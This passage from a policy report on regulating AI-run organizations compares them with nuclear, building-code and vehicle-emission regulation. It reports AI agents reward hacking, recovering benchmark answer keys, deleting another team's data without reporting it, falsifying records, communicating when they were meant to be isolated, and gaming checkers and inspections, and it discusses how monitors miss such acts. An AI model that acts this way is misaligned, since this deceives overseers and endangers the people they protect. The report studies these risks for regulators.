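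Some discussions of AI safety rely on the same multiplication. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) gives an example in which each safety technique fails one time in ten. Ten techniques would all fail together only once in 10 billion times if their failures were independent, but once in ten times if they all had the same weakness.

### Do AI models make the same mistakes?

Nuclear engineers can estimate β from records of real equipment failures, which the NRC collects in a database. Nobody has comparable records for AI checkers, but several studies suggest that β is well above zero.

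*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with the 33 percent expected from random guessing. Models from the same company made more similar errors. So did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them, so shared errors may persist as models improve.

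Those percentages leave out the cases in which only one model was wrong, so they are not estimates of β. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) measured joint failures more directly by repeating an experiment from 1986. In that experiment, 27 programmers separately wrote software to decide whether to launch a missile interceptor, and their programs failed together far more often than expected by chance. In the 2026 version, AI agents using a range of models wrote 48 programs in three programming languages. Two or more programs failed together in 429 of a million tests, compared with about 115 expected if their failures had been independent.

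Redundancy still helped, since a single program failed 387 times on average and a majority vote among three failed 131 times. But if the failures had been independent, the vote would have failed less than once on average. Ron and colleagues traced many of the shared failures to difficult or ambiguous parts of the instructions. A badly written recall notice could similarly confuse two checkers from different developers.

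A majority vote among models can even be less accurate than the best model alone. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority answer of 15 models was right 84.3 percent of the time, while the best model was right 90.5 percent. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4 percent of the questions, but voting provided no way to tell which answer was correct.

The method of combining the models' answers can also fail. Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (*More Agents, More Reliable?*, 2026) had three models read official web pages and list the hazards of nine chemicals. The best model made no mistakes in 90 runs, and a majority vote made one. They calculated that if the vote-counting software failed 5 percent of the time, the vote would lose most of its advantage over the second-best model. The models were small and the sample was tiny, so the ranking matters less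 than the method, which treats the vote-counting software as another component that can fail.

The distributor can avoid the problem with majorities by letting either checker stop a delivery, but this would cause more false alarms. If each checker wrongly stopped 1 percent of the 50,000 orders each day, together they could block up to 1,000 good orders, and the managing agent would have a reason to make them less strict.

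### When failures are not accidents

All these calculations assume that nothing is searching for a way past the checkers. Suppose an agent with a target for reducing waste keeps changing the description of recalled salmon until both checkers let it through. If each attempt has an independent 1-in-925 chance, a thousand attempts would succeed about two times in three. The agent could then reuse the description that worked, and the checkers would miss nearly every recalled lot instead of 1 in 925. The agent needn't intend any harm, since automatically retrying after each rejection would run the same search.

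According to *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025), AI differs fundamentally from ordinary engineering because an AI system, unlike a pump, can find and exploit weaknesses that its designers never considered. Agents can also undermine the independence of their checkers by communicating with them. In OpenAI's test, agents communicated with each other when they were supposed to be isolated.

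Nuclear regulators have long faced a similar problem with sabotage. The NRC specifies the kind of attackers that a plant must be able to defeat and tests the guards with mock attacks, rather than relying on an estimate of how often terrorists will attack. The distributor's regulator could likewise require the company to hire outsiders to try to get recalled goods past the checkers. It could also limit the search to three attempts by requiring the software to lock a package after the third rejection and alert a person.

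### Calculating the risks of AI

Wisakanto and colleagues have adapted probabilistic risk assessment for AI developers, evaluators and regulators. Assessors choose a broad band for how likely a harm is, rather than an exact probability, and another for how severe it would be, and write down their evidence and assumptions. A workbook combines the results into a report card. The bands avoid implying precision that the data don't support, but they couldn't support limits like the NRC's, because an estimate that might be wrong by a factor of ten can't show whether a change adds 1 or 10 accidents per million years.

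The method is also hard to apply to AI. Engineers can calculate a power grid's reliability from its generators, transformers and cables, but nobody can divide a language model into parts with known failure rates. At the food distributor, an analyst could treat each whole agent as a part. However, the NRC requires a plant's assessment to match the plant as built and currently run, and the distributor would find such a match as hard to maintain as an up-to-date safety case.

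Jackson and colleagues held a workshop with 22 experts on the wider problem, concentrating on catastrophic risks such as AI-assisted cyberattacks. They report that the EU's code of practice for the most advanced models calls for "state of the art" risk modeling without defining it, and that experts don't agree on what it is. The available data have serious gaps:

- Benchmarks show whether a model can do something, but not how often it will do it in practice.
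- Incident reports are selective, and often don't explain what the AI contributed.
- Expert estimates are slow to collect and prone to bias, and experts need real data to calibrate them.

Shared causes make the shortage worse. A model with 5 uncertain quantities has 10 pairs that might be related, and a model with 10 quantities has 45 pairs. According to Jackson and colleagues, most current risk models assume that the quantities are independent, an assumption that is rarely justified.

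The distributor's risk would be easier to assess than that of a catastrophe that has never happened. The company handles enough orders to measure its common mistakes within days, and it could plant fake recalls to test its checkers. Tunctürk and colleagues estimate a range for the failure rate of this kind of system from each agent's test results, the mix of jobs the system receives and the rule for combining answers. But their tests used only nine chemicals, and when they treated each chemical, rather than each repeated run, as one observation, the range became too wide to tell whether the vote performed differently from the best model.

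A fault tree can be useful even without reliable numbers, because drawing one reveals what the safeguards have in common.

| What both checkers share | How both could miss a lot | How to separate them |
|---|---|---|
| The recall notice | The lot number is ambiguous | Have the food authority publish lot numbers in a fixed format |
| The company's records | An agent has entered the wrong lot | Have one checker read the code printed on the package |
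| The AI model | It misreads an unusual date | Replace one checker with ordinary software |
| The update schedule | A faulty new version breaks both overnight | Update one checker a week after the other |

Suppose the distributor has scanners that read the printed codes, and asks to remove them because its two AI checkers together miss only 1 recalled lot in 10,000. A regulator following the NRC's approach would first ask for evidence that the checkers fail independently. Even if the evidence were good, the regulator could refuse, because the scanners protect customers from mistakes and tricks that nobody has thought to include in the calculation.

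## What have performance-based building codes shown?

American nuclear regulators kept most of their older rules and added risk calculations to them. New Zealand changed its building regulation more completely. Its Building Act 1991, and a national code that took effect in January 1993, let builders depart from detailed construction rules if their buildings would achieve the required results. Over the next dozen years, builders put up tens of thousands of homes that leaked and rotted.

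### How the code works

Layton, in *Regulating the Building Industry*, traces the reform to the late 1970s, when builders began to object to heavy-handed regulation. The government hoped that a performance-based code would make construction cheaper and more inventive. Such a code starts with a broad purpose and becomes more specific in stages. This is how clause E2, on keeping out rain, does it:

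| Level | What clause E2 requires |
|---|---|
| Objective | Protect people from illness or injury caused by moisture from outside |
| Functional requirement | Buildings must adequately resist moisture getting in and building up |
| Performance criterion | Roofs and outside walls must keep out water that could cause "undue dampness" or damage parts of the building |
| Ways to comply | Follow an official "acceptable solution", or show that another design meets the criterion |

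The first three levels are compulsory, according to *E2 External Moisture*, a page on the government's Building Performance website. At the fourth, the builder can choose to follow an acceptable solution, a ready-made design that counts as compliance and so works like an optional prescriptive rule. The current one for E2 covers buildings up to 10 meters tall and uses a table of risk factors to determine which kinds of cladding (the outer skin of a wall) suit a design. A builder who chooses another approach must persuade the council that it complies, using tests, expert advice or comparisons with approved designs.

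The criterion is a loose standard, because it doesn't define how much dampness is "undue". Coglianese and colleagues also distinguish standards that rely on measurement, such as a limit on emissions from a chimney, from those that rely on prediction. Clause E2 relies on prediction, because the council approves a design before the building has been exposed to rain. Clause B2, on durability, does too, because it requires a building's structure to last at least 50 years and its cladding 15, and nobody can measure those lifespans when construction finishes.

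### Why the homes leaked

In the mid-1990s, New Zealanders began buying Mediterranean-style homes with smooth plaster walls, balconies and no eaves. Local planning rules let a house without eaves fill more of its plot. Builders covered the timber frames with fiber cement, stucco or plaster-coated polystyrene, often leaving no gap behind the cladding for water to drain.

New Zealand is wetter than the Mediterranean, and wind drove rain into the cracks and joints. Older houses also let in some water, but it could get out. Many of the new ones trapped it, and some lacked even flashings, the strips that carry water away from joints around windows and doors. From 1995, builders also often used untreated timber, which seems to rot faster when wet. *Report of the Overview Group on the Weathertightness of Buildings* (Hunn, Bond and Kernohan, 2002), from the first official inquiry, describes frames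 with large sections that had rotted away within two years of construction. But the rot was inside the walls, and owners who knew about it had reason to keep quiet to protect the value of their homes.

Hunn and colleagues concluded that unusual cladding had become too easy to approve, although designers complained that councils were slow to accept unusual designs. Councils relied on appraisals, mainly from BRANZ, the building industry's research association. BRANZ had appraised about 26 cladding systems, but Hunn and colleagues knew of no specific tests of whether the systems kept out the weather. Under a typical appraisal, a product would meet the code if people designed, installed and maintained it correctly, so the council had to find out whether they would.

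The government had a stricter accreditation scheme, but manufacturers found it slow and expensive, and they didn't need it while councils accepted appraisals. The scheme had accredited only 11 products, none of them cladding.

The Act also did not require anyone to inspect a building during construction. The council only had to be "satisfied on reasonable grounds" that the work complied. There was little evidence that inspectors checked the flashings before cladding covered them, and some councils judged their staff by how quickly they issued consents. Inspectors also put more effort into clauses with something definite to check. The clause on structural strength had detailed criteria, while the official method for testing whether houses kept rain out was nine lines long.

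Developers could also avoid the council's inspectors by hiring a private certifier. According to May, many certifiers were poorly trained, and developers could choose a lenient certifier as well as a lenient town. A certifier who insisted on inspecting the flashings risked losing the next job to one who didn't.

Responsibility was just as hard to assign on the building site. A large project could have more than 50 subcontractors, and the workers who installed the cladding might know nothing about how the windows next to it kept out water. Companies that built 100 or more houses a year from standard designs generally avoided leaks. They had practice at fitting the same parts together, but their designs were also more traditional, so the comparison doesn't prove that better coordination would have kept the other homes dry.

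### The bill

In 2002, Hunn and colleagues estimated that repairing a decade's worth of apartments would cost NZ$120 million to NZ$240 million, assuming NZ$20,000 per home needing work. They admitted that nobody knew the extent of the damage. In 2009, the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers estimated for the government that 42,000 homes of all kinds had failed, within a range of 22,000 to 89,000. It put the total cost at NZ$11.3 billion, or about NZ$270,000 per home. An expert panel preferred the top figure of 89,000 homes and put the cost at almost NZ$23 billion, according to Building Today's *Weathertightness*, but officials thought this was probably too high.

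Many of the firms responsible had gone out of business and couldn't pay. Several builders went into receivership, and private certifiers lost the insurance they legally needed to operate. New Zealand has "joint and several" liability, under which a negligent party may have to pay the shares of others who can't. Councils can raise local taxes, so they paid much of the settlements. The national government later offered to pay a quarter of the approved repair costs, and participating councils another quarter, if owners agreed not to sue them.

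The Building Act 2004 required councils to pass an independent assessment of their staff and procedures before they could approve buildings. Private firms could still apply, but under stricter conditions. When Layton wrote, 69 councils and no private firms had accreditation. Officials also rewrote the acceptable solutions, the code's ready-made route to compliance, to require treated timber in most frames and a drained gap behind cladding on riskier designs. New Zealand therefore kept its performance-based code but made this route much more prescriptive.

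That did not end the leaks. BRANZ's *Industry perceptions of weathertightness failure in residential construction* asked people in the industry why new homes still leaked, and their answers pointed to the way the whole industry works rather than to one bad product or rule.

### Was the code to blame?

May blames a lack of accountability, which he calls the "Achilles' heel" of performance-based regulation. The new system gave builders freedom without making anyone answer for the results. He thinks better checks were possible, but the government wanted a smaller state and lighter enforcement, and trusted the market to correct mistakes. He also thinks homes would have leaked under the old prescriptive rules, but that someone would very likely have dealt with the problem before it became a crisis.

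The last part of this argument is doubtful, because more prescriptive rules didn't guarantee early detection of a similar cladding problem in Vancouver. The city tried revised guidelines, which failed, and took another three years to impose a moratorium on most construction of the main type. Hunn and colleagues cite an estimate of 50,000 affected homes there, more than PricewaterhouseCoopers' central figure for New Zealand.

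Clause E2 of New Zealand's building code required walls to keep out harmful water, but the code gave inspectors almost no way to tell in advance whether a new type of wall would do so. The Regulatory Review's *The Performance of Regulatory Performance Standards* gives a different explanation, that the standards covered durability and stability but not weatherproofing, which is wrong because clause E2 covered it.

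Hunn and colleagues found too little evidence to blame the performance-based approach itself, and almost nobody in the industry wanted the old rules back. The cladding, the untreated timber, the fashion for houses without eaves and the shortage of skilled workers all contributed. May's explanation is still useful because it identifies what these causes had in common: at each stage, somebody could have stopped the work but had little reason to.

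### What the codes achieved

Hunn's inquiry accepted that the 1991 Act had helped builders develop new and cheaper methods. Layton argues that the savings could have outweighed the cost of the leaks. He converts the NZ$11.3 billion to 1991 prices, discounts it because much of the spending came years later, and removes taxes and the failures he thinks would have happened anyway. He then adds a small amount for buildings other than homes, which brings the cost to NZ$1.43 billion. New Zealand constructed NZ$77.4 billion worth of buildings from 1993 to 2005, so a productivity gain of about 1.8 percent would have covered that cost.

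However, Layton discounts the cost of the repairs but not the value of the buildings. Discounting both the same way raises the break-even gain to about 3.5 percent. He also leaves out illness and stress, which he considers hard to quantify, and has no measurement of the actual gain. His calculation is a good reason not to treat the repair bill as the net cost of the reform, but it doesn't show that the reform paid off.

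Fire engineers have probably made the most use of performance-based codes. Instead of dividing a tall atrium with fire walls, for example, an engineer might show that fans would keep smoke above people's heads until everyone got out. The American code that May describes requires a design to pass eight fire scenarios. Its critics say that computer models can't reliably predict how a fire will spread or how people will behave. Regulators also have to decide what counts as safe enough. In one survey of American officials who helped write building codes, only 20 percent were comfortable naming an acceptable number of deaths.

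### Grenfell Tower

England's building regulations also combine broad requirements with official guidance. They require a building's outside walls to adequately resist the spread of fire, given the building's height, use and position. On June 14, 2017, a kitchen fire in Grenfell Tower, a London apartment block, spread to cladding panels with a flammable plastic core and killed 72 people.

The public inquiry found in 2019 that the walls had not met the requirement. According to its final report in 2024, the building industry came to use such materials partly because many designers and builders treated the guidance as if it were the law. They looked for products with the right rating instead of asking whether the finished wall would spread fire. The guidance was also poor because it relied on a rating called Class 0, which came from tests of how a surface burned and was a bad guide to how panels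 with a plastic core would burn. Officials knew that similar panels had burned violently in a 2001 test, but they did not tighten the guidance. In New Zealand, by contrast, inspectors had too little guidance on cladding.

The inquiry also found that Arconic, which made the panels, had concealed how dangerous they could be. It concluded that the British Board of Agrément, which certified them, had failed to reconcile the need for rigor with its need to attract and keep manufacturers as customers. But removing this commercial conflict would not have been enough. The official who approved the work at Grenfell worked for the local council, and he was overworked and knew little about the risks of such panels.

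England responded by combining several styles of regulation. In 2018 it banned combustible materials in the outside walls of new residential buildings over 18 meters tall, which is a prescriptive rule. Under the Building Safety Act 2022, developers of high-rise homes can no longer choose who checks their work. A national regulator must approve the design before construction starts and the finished building before anyone moves in. The Act also requires a safety case report for each occupied residential building at least 18 meters or seven stories tall. A legally accountable owner or manager must assess the risks of fire spreading and of structural failure, and take reasonable steps to control them. Unlike an oil platform, which can't operate until its regulator accepts its safety case, these buildings stay occupied while the building regulator works through the reports.

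### Who should pay?

A New Zealand bill that passed its first reading on July 2, 2026, would change who pays for building defects. It would replace joint and several liability with proportionate liability, under which each responsible party pays only for its own share of the damage. Suppose repairs cost NZ$300,000, and a court holds the builder 60 percent responsible and the designer and the council 20 percent each. If the builder is bankrupt, the designer and council currently have to cover the full NZ$300,000. Under the bill, they would pay NZ$120,000 between them, and the owner would have to pay the remaining NZ$180,000.

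To protect owners, the bill would require warranties on most new homes and on major renovations, covering defects for at least one year and structural defects for ten. Designers would also have to carry insurance. In *Proportionate liability*, the law firm MinterEllisonRuddWatts supports the change but expects a greater risk that owners will not recover their full losses. The new rules would apply only to buildings that get consent after the bill becomes law, and Simpson Grierson, in *Big changes to liability for building work*, expects them to take at least two years to have any effect. Public submissions were open until November 15, 2026.

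The government is also reducing inspections. Since September 7, 2026, approved plumbers and drainlayers have been able to certify their own work, according to New Zealand Government's *Speech* (2026). The minister argued that this would save time on simple jobs and free inspectors for work that needs them. The plumbers need a special endorsement, but the scheme relies on them to report their own mistakes.

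### What this means for AI-run organizations

The food distributor could also pass an inspection and harm people much later. A listeria infection can take up to 70 days to cause symptoms, and the company would ship 3.5 million orders in that time. Its regulator would need to check for earlier signs of trouble, for example by swabbing the warehouse for bacteria, much as a building inspector would check the flashings before the cladding goes on.

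If customers got sick, several firms might share the blame. One company built the AI model, another wrote the software that runs the agents, a third supplied the temperature probes, and contractors loaded the trucks. Each could argue that its part worked when used as directed, a qualification also found in the cladding appraisals. The distributor might close and leave no money for claims. Its customers would then lose the distributor's share under proportionate liability, while under joint and several liability the richest firm might pay for everything, even if it had done little wrong. The regulator could reduce the problem by requiring the distributor to buy insurance before it opens and by making one firm responsible for how the parts work together.

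An AI-run company could also search for a lenient certifier more thoroughly than any property developer. Its agents could send the same application to 20 certifiers in an afternoon and hire the one that asked the fewest questions. A regulator could prevent this by choosing the certifier, much as England now does for high-rise homes, but the certifier would still need the time and knowledge that the official at Grenfell lacked.

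The comparison has limits, because a building, like an oil platform, mostly stays as its builders left it. Investigators in New Zealand could open a wall after ten years and see that the flashings were missing, but the distributor's agents would have changed their instructions many times in ten years. The distributor is more like Grenfell Tower in this respect, which had stood for more than 40 years before a renovation wrapped it in flammable panels. But the distributor would be far easier to repair. Recladding a leaky home cost about NZ$300,000 on average, according to the expert panel, while the distributor could correct a bad instruction to all 400 agents in minutes if somebody noticed it.

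## Can an AI-run organization be judged by its results?

New Zealand's councils had to approve walls years before anyone could see whether they leaked. Where results appear sooner, performance-based regulation is attractive for AI-run organizations because a regulator that can measure a company's effects on people doesn't need to understand how the company works. Nobody can follow the food distributor's 200,000 decisions a day, but a health department could try to count the customers who get sick.

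### The best case: driverless cars

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. By its own analysis, its cars had 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, 82 percent fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. Over the full distance, its cars had about 182 of these crashes, and human drivers would have had about 1,023. For crashes with a serious injury or death, the figures were about 3 for Waymo and about 58 for human drivers.

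The comparison depends on how Waymo adjusts the human crash rate. Waymo must report even minor contact to federal regulators, while human drivers fail to report about 32 percent of injury crashes to the police, so the company raises the human rate to compensate. Without this adjustment for underreporting, the reduction would be about 74 percent. Waymo also gives more weight to human crashes in the neighborhoods where its taxis drive most. Waymo researchers Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues used similar methods in the peer-reviewed paper *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), which covered the first 56.7 million miles.

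An outside study supports the general conclusion. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers over about 50 million miles, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). But the two analyses disagree about San Francisco. Waymo's injury figures show a 90 percent reduction there, its best result in any city. The IIHS found a 35 percent reduction, the smallest of the three cities in ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026). The studies cover different mileage and may count different crashes, so both could be right. If a regulator required cars to be, for example, half as dangerous as human drivers, its choice of which crashes to count could determine whether Waymo passed in San Francisco.

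Driving suits this approach unusually well. People notice crashes, and the other driver has good reason to report them. Crashes are common enough to calculate a rate and compare it with that of human drivers. The figures come from ordinary trips, so the company has no separate test to prepare for. The food distributor has few of these advantages. A diner who falls ill weeks after a meal may never connect the illness with one delivery of salmon.

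California acted against Waymo without waiting for a crash. On November 5, 2026, three Waymo cars drove into a construction closure on Route 101 (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). Another tried to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic on Highway 280. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles banned the company from freeways starting November 11, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Paoletto, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, 2026). Waymo said there were no injuries or collisions at the construction site. It then stopped freeway rides in all its markets (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

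Waymo's crash comparison excludes freeways, so the ban is consistent with the crash record. A good result in one setting is weak evidence about another. Waymo itself relies on a safety case, rather than its crash record, to decide whether a new version of its software is safe enough to release. It uses the crash data afterwards to check that judgment.

### Engines that passed the test

Most performance standards depend on a test, and a firm that knows the test can pass it without achieving what the regulator wanted. In *The Law of the Test*, Coglianese and Nash (2017) traced how this happened with American diesel trucks.

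The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) limited how much nitrogen oxide, an ingredient of smog, a new truck engine could emit. A laboratory ran the engine at more than a dozen combinations of speed and torque (turning force) and averaged the results, according to The Regulatory Review's *What Volkswagen Reveals about the Limits of Performance-Based Regulation*. In the 1990s, manufacturers programmed engine computers to meet the limit under those conditions. After a truck had been on the open road for a while, the computer switched to settings that saved fuel and polluted more.

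The seven companies involved, including Caterpillar, Cummins and Volvo, had about 95 percent of the US diesel engine market. Their engines emitted up to three times the limit on highways, according to ICCT's *A Historical Review of the U.S. Vehicle Emission Compliance Program*. Coglianese and Nash report in *The Challenges of Performance-Based Regulation* that the excess emissions totaled more than a million tons and may have contributed to over 4,100 early deaths. By one estimate, the extra pollution equaled that of 65 million more cars a year.

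The EPA found the problem largely by luck. One of its engineers, Leo Breton, had invented a device that measured emissions from a moving vehicle. Staff who were gathering data for a different rule fitted it to a couple of trucks, drove them around Virginia and noticed that the emission controls were not behaving as expected. Around the same time, an engine manufacturer anonymously reported its competitors. The device wasn't accurate enough for court, so the EPA had the companies bring in engines and ran them on the official test and then on slightly altered versions, which gave very different results. In 1998 the companies agreed to pay $83.4 million in penalties, and the whole settlement, including recalls and cleaner engines, cost them more than $1 billion.

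The manufacturers denied that they had installed "defeat devices", the legal term for equipment that disables emission controls. Some critics sided with them. *Regulation by Litigation* argues that the EPA used the lawsuit to get pollution cuts that it could not get by writing a rule. *Taking Enforcement on its Own Terms* replies that the case was ordinary enforcement. Any limit that relies on a test invites this dispute, because a firm can claim that passing the test is all the law requires.

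Volkswagen did much the same with its diesel cars for nearly seven years, until 2015. The cars met the limit when connected to laboratory monitors but exceeded it by more than 40 times on the road. *Lie of Emission* reports that over 11 million vehicles had the device, and Coglianese and Nash report a $14.7 billion judgment against the company. The EPA had introduced on-road limits for heavy-duty engines after 1998, but these did not cover Volkswagen's cars. Regulators discovered the cheating only because a small nonprofit paid a university researcher to test two of the cars on the road.

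A company can also exploit what a test leaves out. In the early 1990s, General Motors changed the fuel mixture in some Cadillacs to stop them from stalling when the heating or air conditioning was on. With either running, the cars emitted up to 10 grams of carbon monoxide per mile, against a limit of 3.4. The official test was run with both off, so the cars passed. The company later recalled 470,000 of them. ICCT reports that GM first made the change because customers complained, but that technicians knew its effect on emissions and concealed it.

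The food distributor could also end up doing well only where it is tested, without anyone deciding to cheat. Suppose the regulator checks the temperature of deliveries to 20 restaurants, and the managing agent has a target for passing those checks. The routing agent tries different trucks and finds that scores improve when the newest ones serve those 20 addresses, which leaves the oldest trucks to carry chicken to everyone else. Investigators might find only a series of sensible-looking adjustments, with no equivalent of the Volkswagen engineers who planned the deception.

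### Other weaknesses of performance standards

Presidents Clinton, George W. Bush and Obama all praised performance standards or told agencies to favor them. In The Regulatory Review's *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards*, the legal scholar Cary Coglianese argues that this enthusiasm rests mostly on theory. He warns of fraud and "teaching to the test", and says the standards don't end conflict, since companies and environmental groups have often sued the EPA over them.

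Coglianese also describes "tunnel vision", in which a firm meets a standard by sacrificing something the regulator forgot to include. American regulators required medicine bottles that children couldn't open. Adults struggled with them too, and some left the bottles open, which increased the risk of poisoning. The first airbag standard used crash-test dummies the size of an average man, and airbags that met it killed children and smaller adults in otherwise minor accidents. Regulators later corrected both standards by adding to the tests.

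A limit on illnesses could have a similar effect on the food distributor. Listeria is most dangerous to elderly people, pregnant women and people with weak immune systems. Agents trying to reduce the number of illnesses might stop supplying hospitals and nursing homes, which would improve the company's results without making its food any cleaner.

Coglianese doesn't conclude that regulators should abandon performance standards, and he accepts that other types of rule can have the same faults. He advises regulators to watch how firms use the freedom these standards give them. That takes more effort when a firm can try thousands of ways a day to meet a target.

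### Do AI agents cheat on tests?

Programmers had to tell Volkswagen's software how to recognize a test, but AI agents can sometimes work it out themselves. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) describes a case of "reward hacking", which means getting a high score in a way that the task's designer didn't intend. While answering hard research questions, Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes inferred which benchmark it was taking and looked for the answers online. Anthropic found 18 attempts to recover the answer key, two of which succeeded.

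In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of how AI models behave in safety tests. One of the tests measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. It puts each of 20 models through 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments and repeats every variant five times, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, crossing a boundary, or reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report this.

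The table gives some of the scores. Those for Claude, Grok and Gemini 3.8 Flash come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the tracker.

| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
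| Google's Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| SpaceX's Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

A company could greatly reduce cheating by choosing a different model, and a regulator could encourage or require that choice. But if each of the distributor's 400 agents met one such situation a day, even the best model would cheat about three times a day, and the worst about 250 times. The rates in a real company could be higher or lower, because Gray Swan chose the scenarios to measure cheating. It keeps the scenarios private so that developers can't train on them, even by accident.

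*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports cheating in every model the institute examined. In the tests, a model had to hack into a simulated system while staying within set rules. One test was impossible because of a mistake in its setup, but a model kept trying. It ran code on an outside service in an attempt to break into the institute's own systems, and set off a security alert. The institute found no clear tendency for more capable models to cheat more, and thinks that training matters more than ability.

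A regulator couldn't solve the problem by questioning the agents. When the institute asked models about their cheating, they described it as wrong less than half the time, and their written reasoning often didn't mention it. Instructions don't reliably help either. Rogero cites a 2025 experiment by METR in which a model cheated in 80 percent of attempts at a task. It cheated at the same rate when told not to cheat, and in 95 percent of attempts when told to use only methods that the designer had probably intended.

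Most of this evidence concerns agents cheating to get a better score. There is less evidence on how often agents behave well during a test and badly afterwards, as Volkswagen did. But agents do misbehave in ordinary work. Rogero reports that the nonprofit Transluce searched records of real coding sessions for agents that exaggerated their success or weakened the checks on their work, and classed nearly 2 percent of sessions as severe.

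### How much does a clean record prove?

Honest measurement can still reveal little about rare harms. Suppose each order has the same chance, p, of making someone ill, and that what happens to one order doesn't affect another. The chance that n orders in a row harm nobody is

(1 − p)ⁿ

A regulator that sees n harmless orders wants to know how large p could still be. The usual convention is to find the value of p at which such a clean record would occur only 5 percent of the time:

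(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost the same as −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

If n trials produce no failures, the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and the distributor's figure of 300 recall drills comes from it.

The distributor ships 1.5 million orders in 30 days. If none of them harms anyone, the upper bound on the rate of harmful orders is 3 divided by 1.5 million, or 2 per million. The company ships about 18 million orders a year, so even after a month without harm, the true number of harmful orders could be anywhere from zero to about 36 a year.

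| What the regulator wants to show | Clean record needed | Time it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 1 order in 1,000 arrives warm | 3,000 orders | About an hour and a half |
| Fewer than 1 order in a million makes someone ill | 3 million orders | 60 days |
| A disaster happens less than once a century | 300 years of operation | 300 years |

A single failure raises the 3 in the formula to about 4.7, so the company would then need 4.7 million orders to satisfy the second row. The regulator can easily judge the company by the results in the first row and perhaps by those in the second, but not by those in the third, because no company's record is long enough.

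The rule also assumes that the regulator learns of every failure. Listeria is slow to cause symptoms, so harmful orders may have gone out in a month without complaints. Orders are also not fully independent, because one contaminated batch can reach many customers. If 50 orders share each batch, the month's 1.5 million orders amount to only 30,000 independent trials. The upper bound becomes 1 bad batch in 10,000, or about 36 bad batches and more than 1,800 harmful orders a year.

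Waymo's figures for individual cities illustrate the rule. In Atlanta its cars had no serious-injury crashes in 8.6 million miles, which gives an upper bound of 0.35 per million miles. The human rate there is 0.22, so the Atlanta record alone doesn't show that the cars are safer in this respect. In Austin they had none in 21.1 million miles, which gives an upper bound of 0.14. That is below the human rate of 0.17, so the Austin record does show that the cars are safer in this respect.

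A system's clean record also may not carry over to its replacement. If the distributor replaces its model after ten months, a cautious regulator would restart the count, because the new agents might fail in ways the old ones didn't. Waymo's total combines miles from different versions of its software, so it is better evidence about how the company develops and releases software than about the version now on the road.

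Regulators could get results faster by pooling companies' records, since 300 similar distributors would accumulate 300 years of operation in one year. But if they all rented the same model, a single flaw in it could cause failures at many of them, so their records would be much weaker evidence than 300 independent ones.

### Testing without warning

The EPA exposed the truck engines by changing the test slightly. The distributor's regulator could do better by having ordinary restaurants place orders on its behalf and sending the chicken to a laboratory. The agents couldn't give those orders special treatment unless they could distinguish them from other orders.

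Over time, an AI-run supplier would probably detect the regulator's undercover buyers. Agents that see every order might notice that certain restaurants buy one box of everything, never complain, and started ordering after the last inspection. The regulator would have to keep changing its buyers and make their orders look normal, as a good undercover inspector does now.

Surprise checks make it harder for the company to game the test, but they don't make rare defects easier to find. If the regulator bought 300 boxes and found nothing wrong, it could conclude that fewer than about 1 percent were bad. To lower that limit to 2 per million, it would have to buy 1.5 million boxes, which is a month of the company's output.

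### Monitoring real use

The 1998 settlement added a limit on what truck engines emit in use, generally 1.25 or 1.5 times the laboratory limit. This in-use limit became mandatory for all manufacturers in 2007. Manufacturers do most of the testing themselves with portable equipment, but each year the EPA can select up to a quarter of a manufacturer's larger engine families for testing. Federal rules also ban defeat devices in heavy-duty engines and let the agency order tests on any engine (eCFR, *§ 86.004-16 Prohibition of defeat devices*).

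The distributor could go further than truck makers and measure every delivery. A sealed recorder in each crate could send temperatures straight to the regulator, bypassing software that the agents control. The agents would then gain nothing from detecting a test, because every delivery would be tested. They could still try to exploit weak points in the measurement, for example by packing the recorder next to the ice.

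Monitoring can also cover what the agents do. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 25 cases that combined overreach with deception, and in five the agent took steps that could have fooled a user who looked more closely. No agent in these cases effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence, so METR judged that routine monitoring could catch them all. In OpenAI's July incident, however, agents falsified parts of the record. Automated monitors also miss things. The AI Security Institute treats its counts of cheating as minimums, and NIST gives a similar warning about the figures from its search of old test records for cheating.

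### Counting near misses

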